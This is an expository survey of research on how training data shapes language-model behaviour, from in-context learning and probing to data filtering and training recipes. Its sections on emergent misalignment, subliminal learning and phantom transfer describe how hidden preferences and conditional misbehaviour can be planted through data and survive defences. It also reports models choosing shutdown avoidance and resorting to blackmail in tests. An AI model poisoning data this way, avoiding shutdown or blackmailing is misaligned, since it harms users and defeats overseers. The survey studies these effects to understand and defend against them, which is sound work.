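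Nadkarni and colleagues suggested that a model might learn a fact from chains of documents. The small models in this experiment made poor use of such chains when they answered directly, but their training data was much simpler than natural text. The researchers also chose networks with strong connections, because otherwise a model could get close to the right answer from overall frequencies alone.

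### Learning from the prompt

Models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of the training data produce this ability. They used pictures of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight labelled pictures and then a ninth, whose label the model had to predict.

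Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In some sequences, which the researchers call "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could also copy the label. To test learning from the prompt, the researchers used two new characters and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1, so guessing would be right half the time. To test memorisation, they used familiar characters whose labels did not appear earlier in the sequence.

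Increasing the share of bursty sequences made models better at learning from the prompt and worse at memorising labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with the bursty share fixed at 90%, had the same two effects. In these experiments, models needed both bursty sequences and many characters to learn from the prompt. They also learned more from the prompt when labels were harder to memorise, either because each character had several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence, or because the pictures of a character varied more.

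These settings aren't completely separate, because the model sees each character less often when there are more of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an effect comes from the number of characters or from their rarity. The team also created a set of 12,800 characters by rotating and reflecting the originals. Some characters are symmetrical, so the same picture could then have several labels, and that alone encourages learning from the prompt.

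In all these experiments, models that learned well from the prompt memorised poorly. To get both abilities in one model, the team made some characters more common than others, according to a power law:

probability of the character ranked x ∝ 1 / x^α

When α is 0, all characters are equally common. When α is 1, the most common of 12,800 characters makes up about 10% of the data, and the ten most common make up about 29%. A model trained on this data memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from the prompt. At α = 3, three characters made up 97% of the data, and the model learned little from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a power law, with an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match with α = 1 a coincidence and warn that the best value may depend on the training procedure.

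Recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance at learning from the prompt when trained on the same data. This was true even when they had as many parameters as the transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The data properties were therefore sufficient only in combination with a particular architecture.

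Results about architecture can also depend on the task. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained models to answer counterfactual questions about pairs of numbers in the prompt. The pairs follow the equation

y = βx + u

where β is the same for every pair in a prompt and u is noise that differs between pairs. The model has to predict what y would have been for one of the pairs if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and one pair is x = 3, y = 7. The noise must be 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The model can skip the explicit calculation of the noise by starting from the observed y and adding β times the change in x, but it still has to estimate β from the other examples.

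Recurrent networks could do this, although a transformer was more accurate when the prompt contained few examples. One likely reason these results differ from the earlier study's is that every training sequence here required the model to use the prompt, whereas Chan's models could often rely on memorised labels.

Miller and colleagues also varied the diversity of the training data. Each sequence had a hidden parameter that determined β and the noise distributions, and they measured how many different values this parameter effectively took:

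effective number = exp(−Σ p log p)

This number is 1,000 if 1,000 values are equally common, and much smaller if a few of them dominate. The error on counterfactual questions fell as the number rose, including when the test parameters came from a different distribution. The models were small and the data were number sequences with no hidden confounders, so the paper's suggestion that language models might write counterfactual stories in the same way goes well beyond its evidence.

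### Programs with a known causal model

Text often describes the result of a process without describing every stage. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) tested whether a model trained on such text represents the missing stages. Each training text described a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. It gave the initial state, the final state and a program of 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" and "turn_right", but not the states in between. The researchers could calculate those states exactly because they had defined what each action does.

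After training a model with 350 million parameters on a million of these texts, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the robot's position and direction from the model's internal state. A successful probe isn't enough to show that the model represents these things, because the internal state might record only the actions, and the probe might learn to compute the robot's position from them.

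To control for this, Jin and Rinard invented another version of the language in which the turning and moving commands have each other's meanings. For example, "turn_right" might make the robot turn left. The ideal experiment would be to train a second language model on texts from the altered language and see how much worse a probe for the original states performed on it. This would measure the part of the probe's accuracy that depends on what the model learned from the original language. To avoid training a second model, the researchers kept the original one and trained a second probe to predict the states under the altered meanings:

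difference = accuracy for the real states − accuracy for the altered states

They prove that if this difference is positive, so is the effect in the ideal experiment, provided that the altered states are no harder to predict in a specified sense. Swapping the meanings of commands meets this condition because the two languages are equally complex.

The differences were positive in all their tests. For states after 6 to 10 actions, the most complex probe was about 51% accurate, 15 percentage points higher than for the altered states. For states after fewer or more actions, it was about 58% accurate, but the difference was only 7 points. Without the control, the model would have seemed to represent the second group of states better. The training texts had shown the states after 6 to 10 actions as final states but had never shown the others.

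The experiment shows that the process behind the texts affected what the model represents, but it does not show that the model uses these representations when it writes programs. The experiment is also hard to repeat for natural language. For instance, to study whether a model represents parts of speech, researchers would need to know what English would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb.

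### Whether the results apply to natural text

All these experiments show that changing a property of the data was enough to change a model's behaviour in one artificial setting. They don't show that the same property is responsible for that behaviour in models trained on natural text. Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, propose a procedure for closing this gap. They use the term "data probes" for sequences from a fully specified random process. (These are unrelated to the classifiers that read a model's internal state.)

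Under the paper's proposal, researchers would state in advance what effect they expect from changing a setting and what result would refute the claim. They would test the claim on the artificial data and then make a matching change in a realistic setting. If the effect appears only in the artificial data, the paper calls the result "probe-local". None of the six lines of earlier research that the paper compares with its criteria had stated such conditions in advance.

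The paper's own example uses a Markov chain, a process in which each token depends only on the one before it. The chain has 128 tokens and an entropy rate of about 1 bit per token, which makes each token about as unpredictable as a coin toss. Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on sequences from this chain, generated new sequences with the model, and calculated how surprising these were under the true process:

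average surprise = −log₂ p(sequence) / number of tokens

Most long sequences from the chain itself have an average surprise close to 1 bit, and the researchers counted anything between 0.8 and 1.2 bits as typical. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it repeated itself, and the average surprise was 0.69. As they increased the temperature, a setting that makes token choice more random, the average rose to 0.87, then 0.98, then 1.41. An ordinary GPT-2 trained on web text also repeated itself when it always chose the most probable token, and its text went off topic at the highest temperature.

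This is weak support for the proposal because the researchers changed how the model generated text, not the data it learned from, and compared the two models only by reading a few outputs. They acknowledge that the comparison is preliminary. To the objection that artificial sequences leave out the facts, style and social context of real language, they reply that simple processes let researchers isolate one factor and that the results can guide later work on real text. This reply supports using artificial data to form hypotheses, but the hypotheses still need testing on real text.

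The result about varied wording has the best evidence of transfer in this section. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiments with biographies written by Llama, a language model whose prose resembles real biographies more than their templates do. Adding celebrities with five biographies each raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. They also report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on ordinary text. But when Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into OLMo's training, paraphrases had no lasting advantage over exact repetition. The two findings may be compatible, because Chang's team measured the probability of phrases, not whether the model could answer questions after fine-tuning.

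The evidence for the other properties is more indirect. Natural language is bursty and has many rare words, as Chan's explanation requires, but that doesn't show that models learn from prompts for this reason. To test the explanation, researchers could train a model on documents whose passages have been shuffled between them, so that rare words no longer appear in clusters. To test locality, they could remove the documents that mention both a country and its capital's climate, train on the rest, and compare the model's direct answers with its step-by-step answers.

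## Finding the data behind broad traits of a model

A researcher who wants to know why a model says Obama was born in Chicago can search the training corpus for the two names. Broad traits, such as a political lean, a habit of using bold type or a readiness to deceive users, are harder to trace because they show up in answers on many subjects, and no keywords pick out the texts that might have caused them. Some researchers change one property of the training data and check whether a trait appears. Others start with a trait that a model already has, look for the documents that may have caused it, and retrain without them. Changing or adding data has produced clear effects, but removing it often makes surprisingly little difference.

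### The same code with a different request

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open Qwen model specialised for code.

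The team also built two control datasets. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe all three and used them again:

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's code | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary programming task | Flawed | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Sound | No |
| Educational | The task, plus a request for flawed code for a legitimate purpose | Flawed | No |

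The insecure and secure datasets have the same requests, so the difference between the models trained on them must come from the code. But the educational dataset has the same code as the insecure one, so flawed code alone isn't enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley's team suggested that a well-meaning assistant could have written the educational examples, whereas the insecure ones imply bad intentions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational data write insecure code about as often as those trained on the insecure data, so a failure to learn the flawed code can't explain why they don't become broadly misaligned.

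But besides changing the apparent intent, the educational requests also predict flawed code, so the model could learn to behave badly only after requests of that kind. Dubiński's team found some evidence of this. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

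The same thing happened when the team diluted the insecure code with harmless conversations. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 25.0% with a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) asking for answers formatted as Python strings. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under this prompt was still 22.3%. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations was more effective than diluting the insecure code. It cut the rate under this prompt to 0.41% for a model first trained on insecure code alone.

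In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

A researcher who removed the insecure code from a mixed dataset, retrained the model and tested it only on standard questions would see almost no change, and might wrongly conclude that the code had no effect.

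### Unrelated data from a biased source

Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the model that wrote the training data and kept the subject of the data unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, and a search of its training data for text about cats would find nothing, but it named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning.

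The effect seems to require that the teacher and student start as the same model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, cite results in which it almost disappeared when a Qwen model learned from data that GPT-4o had written. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the output. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

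step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so imitating the same numbers could move it in any direction. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the teacher's liking for cats transfers, because Δ may include other changes. The calculation also applies only by analogy when the teacher differs from the student in its prompt rather than its weights.

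Other details of training matter too. In open models, researchers have mostly studied subliminal learning with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Each weakened at ranks below or above its peak, and the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

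The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with an empty one. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt.

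Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of the training method. That fits their results on open models, but Cloud's team also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Draganov's team produced a more robust effect with more ordinary data. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to favour a particular person, country or religion, had it answer everyday prompts briefly, and removed any answers that referred to the favoured subject. Student models from several other model families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. The team tried eleven data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every answer, and none consistently prevented this.

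A shared starting model can't explain these results. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations in pretraining, linking subtle patterns of wording and framing to the same subjects. The effect survives paraphrasing, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiments show that the teacher's hidden instruction caused the preference, but they don't identify which features of the text carried it.

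### Writing about AI in the pretraining corpus

All of these experiments used fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their pretraining corpora contain so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other documents to replace them. For the third and fourth, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

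Each test question described a situation and offered the model a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would serve many possible goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The questions came from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The artificial documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

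| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and unlike the effect of the bad examples, it extended to situations the examples didn't cover. Removing text about AI also helped, but the keyword list covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile machines, so the 14-point drop on the article questions doesn't measure the harm done by negative portrayals alone.

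The experiment has other limits. The error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompts, not across repeated training runs, each of which takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. Choosing between two written options is also different from acting in a real situation.

After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of data on a base model can reverse during post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away.

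### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

In all these studies, the researchers chose the data to change. Tracing a trait that nobody planted requires a way to score documents. An influence function can do this, but only for a specific output, and a single answer represents a broad trait poorly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that encouraged a user to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

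The team instead measures the trait inside the model. Let a(x) be the list of numbers that represents a text x at some layer, and let v be a direction in which a(x) moves when the model shows the trait. The strength of the trait is then

f_v(x) = v · a(x)

The influence formula then estimates how removing a training example z would change f_v, rather than how it would change an output. For the revenge answer, this approach picked out examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

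To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned two open models on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained models for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could also produce a higher "evil" rating than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the full dataset gave a rating near 1, and the selected examples gave one about ten times higher.

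The score v · a(z) measures how strongly the training example itself expresses the trait. It is much faster to compute, taking 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed when the bad examples were mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil even if they make a model behave worse.

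Kowal and colleagues also applied the methods to a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% rated safest by the method that needs less compute gave the same score for following instructions and an evil rating of 0.8. Part of the reduction in the evil rating may come from using less data, because the model became less safe in general as training data increased.

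### Removal that does no better than chance

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove traits that a model acquires in ordinary fine-tuning. They started with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had completed pretraining and midtraining, a later stage with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data OLMo's developers used to turn it into an assistant.

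They chose seven traits: using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each trait, they scored every training example using four kinds of method:

- **Language model judge:** Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated how much it might encourage the trait.
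- **Probe:** a classifier learned to recognise the trait from the model's internal state.
- **Activations:** the researchers compared the change that fine-tuning made to the model's internal state on each example with the change on questions that bring out the trait.
- **EK-FAC:** the influence function approximation estimated each example's effect.

First they tested the methods on a planted trait. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, and removed half of the mixture:

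| Examples removed | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Highest by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Highest by activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Highest by probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Highest by judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less. Some bad examples must therefore contribute more to misalignment than others, unless the difference is noise between training runs.

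For the seven ordinary traits, the researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. Targeted removal clearly reduced only refusal. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly and the model had barely become an assistant. Removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". When the researchers removed more and more of the examples that the judge had linked to presenting both sides, the trait declined no faster than with random removal.

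The researchers then trained a model on coding problems alone. The liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides still appeared, and so did most of the other traits to some degree, but refusals did not increase. Adding the examples that scored highest for refusal brought refusals back, which is good evidence that the model learns refusal from particular examples. Since the liberal lean appeared after training only on coding problems, fine-tuning on political text isn't necessary for it, although the experiment doesn't show where the lean comes from.

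One reader who replied to the post called its title mildly misleading, and a member of the team agreed that the results have no bearing on pretraining. Another questioned a test in which the team removed the markers for bold type from the training data and found that the model used bold just as often. This reader said that the team had edited only the coding data, although the post describes editing all the training data, and that a quick replication with an AI assistant had reduced bold type by editing the right documents. Before fine-tuning, the model used bold in 69% of its answers in the replication, compared with 29% in the original. The reader cautioned that the replication might contain errors.

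The experiment's small scale is a further limitation. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the version that OLMo's developers released.

### Spread through the data, or already in the model

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. One is that fine-tuning teaches these traits through faint cues in so many examples that removing a quarter of the examples still leaves plenty of cues. This is an extreme case of the redundancy that makes leave-one-out effects vanish. The other is that the model has already learned the traits as part of an assistant's character, and any fine-tuning that makes it act like an assistant brings them out.

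The researchers lean towards the second explanation. OLMo's midtraining includes conversations similar to those in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model often drifted off topic, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable, so it had little chance to show the traits. When they started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only usable responses, the results were closer to those of the fine-tuned model. The difference disappeared for some traits but remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

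Starting from a model without midtraining is a more direct test, because that model has had less chance to learn an assistant's habits. Filtering worked somewhat better in this test, especially for the trait of validating feelings, but the researchers still found the effect surprisingly weak. They tested only two traits this way.

A researcher on the phantom-transfer project suspected that both sets of results arise because cues for a whole character are spread across the text in ways that people can't interpret. A member of the filtering team thought it more likely that the phantom-transfer texts contain subtle differences in meaning. For instance, an expert on Catholicism might notice that each document slightly favours it.

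Replacing responses instead of deleting them helps separate the explanations. If a model already has a trait and any assistant data brings it out, it shouldn't matter who wrote the responses. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) scored about the same on safety tests as the released versions, which also undergo reinforcement learning. They therefore searched the fine-tuning data for the source of three unwanted traits: expressing distress when repeatedly told they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

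Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied only which model had written the responses. The date confusion and blackmail persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with OLMo's original responses, which came from two other models. The responses must therefore have caused most of the difference. Expressions of distress hardly depended on which model wrote the responses, so these three traits don't all have the same source.

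The team then changed small groups of responses. For date confusion, they used the 734 prompts for which either set of responses mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 for which either set involved role-play:

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Present |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |

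The last two rows show why a failed removal is weak evidence that the documents didn't matter. Deleting the prompts about dates leaves the model with no examples of how to handle dates, and it seems to generalise from Gemini's other responses instead. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with OLMo's gives the model different examples to follow. Replacement measures the combined effect of removing the old responses and adding the new ones, as with the rewritten refusals in Luo's experiments.

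These experiments point to different explanations for different traits. Date confusion increased smoothly as the team raised the share of Gemini's responses, as one would expect if many examples contributed. Blackmail appeared with much less of Gemini's data. In one test, it increased when the team used Gemini's responses for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the teacher and student had different starting weights, although the phantom-transfer results suggest that hidden cues can sometimes transfer between models.

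### Refusals and specialised knowledge

Filtering works better when a limited set of examples teaches the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 that began to comply with harmful requests during preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two responses. The model complied mainly when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

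The researchers measured how the model's internal state differed between compliant and refusing responses, then ranked training pairs by how closely they matched this difference. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced them by 78%. Twenty language models had written the training responses, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

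This agrees with Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal is unusually easy to filter. Few coding problems warrant a refusal, so the rest of the data probably can't make up for the missing examples.

Specialised knowledge can also be traced to particular training documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents that mentioned sensitive biology topics from a pretraining corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents. When the filtered models had to answer without a list of options, their accuracy on a test of this knowledge fell to chance, while their general abilities hardly changed. EleutherAI's summary of the paper points out that the models had the same size and training settings, so the data must account for the difference.

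The knowledge was also hard to restore. After further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one. But they could use the information when a prompt contained it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason about them.

O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with earlier attempts to filter toxic text, which did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that models learn precise knowledge from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge and so can be learned without specific documents. That would explain why removing less than a tenth of a corpus can eliminate a model's knowledge of a specialised subject but not a broad tendency.

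Tice's experiment can be roughly compared with O'Brien's because its ordinary model was built on O'Brien's unfiltered one. Tice's filter removed about as much data as O'Brien's but targeted text about AI, and it lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Removing pretraining data can therefore weaken a broad tendency, but in Tice's experiment, adding a much smaller amount of text about well-behaved AI systems weakened it far more.

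## Seeds, scale and the rest of the training recipe

Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they removed by repeating others, while Kandpal's team let the corpus shrink. These two interventions could have different effects. Anyone who changes the data also has to decide what happens to the number of training tokens, the order of the texts, the learning rate, the initial weights and the size of the model.

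### What replaces the missing text

Suppose a corpus contains 60 billion tokens of web pages, 30 billion of books and 10 billion of code, and a researcher wants to know what the code contributes. The table shows some ways to train a model without it, in billions of tokens:

| After removing the code | Web | Books | Total | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train once on the rest | 60 | 30 | 90 | Training is 10% shorter |
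| Repeat some of the rest | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 | The model sees some texts twice |
| Add new web pages | 70 | 30 | 100 | The model sees new information |

If the model is trained once on the data left after removing the code, a lower test score could be due to the shorter training. If web text replaces the code, a lower score would show only that the code helped more than the same amount of web text. Training once on the remaining data shows what would have happened if programmers had withheld their code and nobody had looked for a substitute. A developer with a fixed computing budget would learn more from the other two comparisons.

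Frauen and colleagues suggest treating the proportions of a corpus as the treatment in a causal analysis. Such a treatment is continuous, like the dose of a drug, so its effect is a curve or surface instead of a single difference:

m(a) = E[Y(a)], where a = (share of web, share of books, share of code)

Here Y(a) is the model's performance if developers train it on mixture a. The shares must add to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Suppose each percentage point of the corpus adds 0.1 points to a test score if it is web text, 0.2 if it is books and 0.4 if it is code. Moving a percentage point from web text to code then adds 0.3 points, but moving it from books to code adds only 0.2. The effect of adding code is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies what the code replaces.

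Frauen and colleagues propose fitting a model that predicts performance from each source's share of the training data, so that developers don't have to train on every candidate mixture. They don't test the idea. The model's predictions would be least reliable for mixtures unlike any that developers had tried. The shares also leave out differences within each source. For instance, the team points out that filters for toxic text may remove a disproportionate amount of writing in dialect, which could happen without changing the share of web pages.

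### Order and learning rate

Developers often save their best text for the end of training, when the learning rate is low. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this by retraining models with the same high-quality text placed in different tenths of the run. The best position depended on how the learning rate changed over time, and could be well before the end if the rate fell in steps.

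*Straight to Zero* (2025) helps explain this. It scored finished models on their training batches, in the original order. When the learning rate had stayed constant or fallen only to a tenth of its peak, the models fitted the last batches especially closely. When the learning rate had fallen to zero, they did best on batches from slightly before the end, presumably because the final steps were too small to change the models much.

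The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested raising the share of curated text over the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. The change improved the average score when the learning rate stayed constant until that stretch and then fell quickly. It slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule, in which the rate declines gradually throughout training, though a drop that small could be noise between runs. An experiment that moves documents to a later point in training therefore measures their effect only under the schedule it used.

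The learning rate can determine which of two corpora gives better results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a web corpus and another on a version from which they had removed more of the repetitive text. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate, but the more heavily filtered version did at a slightly higher one.

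They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If g is the gradient of the loss on the training text, v the gradient on the test text, H the curvature of the test loss and η the learning rate, then

change in test loss ≈ −η (v · g) + ½ η² gᵀHg

The first term measures how well the training text matches the test text, and the second is a penalty for large steps. Suppose corpus A has a match of 1 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 10, while corpus B has 0.8 and 4. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0078. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B is better.

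A researcher can therefore compare the corpora at the same learning rate or at the best rate for each:

same rate: ℓ(B, η) − ℓ(A, η)

best rates: min_η ℓ(B, η) − min_η ℓ(A, η)

Wang and colleagues argue for the second comparison because developers tune the learning rate to their data before a large run. This makes sense for choosing a corpus. The first comparison is more suitable for explaining an existing model's behaviour, because that model was trained at a particular rate. But if its developers would have chosen another rate for the edited corpus, the change of rate is one of the effects of the edit.

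### How much the seed matters

To explain one particular model, a researcher would use the same seed for both runs. To explain models of that kind, the researcher would average over many seeds, and the number needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *PolyPythias* by adding nine training runs for each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

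Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ was about 0.5 by the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as for evenly spread answers to four-option questions, two models with κ = 0.5 give the same answer to only 62.5% of questions. So if a researcher edits the corpus and retrains with a new seed, many answers will change even if the edit had no effect. These models are small and make many mistakes, so stronger models may agree more often.

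Each seed in this study changed both the initial weights and the data. The training software shuffles the documents and then joins them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed produces sequences that no other run contains. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order. To do that, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

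In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, training loss suddenly spiked and final accuracy was unusually low. If a researcher trained only one model on an edited corpus and got a run like these, the edit would look harmful. Statistics of the weights showed signs of trouble long before accuracy fell, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

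Larger models vary too. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same corpus. With n independent runs on each of two corpora and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is

σ √(2/n)

With σ = 2 and three runs per corpus, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a difference of 1 point could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 32 runs per corpus. Sharing seeds between the two corpora also lowers it if the paired runs then vary together, which is more likely when the edit comes late in training.

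### The outcome as a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the distribution of outputs across training runs with and without each training example, instead of averaging away the variation between runs. They can compare the two distributions by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

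Suppose every model trained on the full corpus gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.5. If one article is removed before training, half of the models give it 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The mean is still 0.5, so the article has no average effect, but removing it makes the models disagree. The variance rises from 0 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.4.

To avoid retraining for every example, the team trains a set of models on the full data and uses unrolling to predict how removing an example would change each model. For a small network that predicts concrete strength, the predicted distribution was closer than the original one to the distribution of retrained models. On images of handwritten digits, the method found examples that had a large effect on the variance but little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed these effects.

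The paper also justifies influence functions in a new way that doesn't require a single best set of weights. Under other assumptions, influence functions approximate what unrolling would give after long enough training. On this view, they estimate how the distribution of trained models shifts. But the result depends on long training, and the paper's demonstrations use networks far smaller than language models.

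### From small models to large ones

Retraining a large model dozens of times is too expensive, so researchers usually change the data for a small model and assume that a large one would respond the same way. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption for whole corpora. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size.

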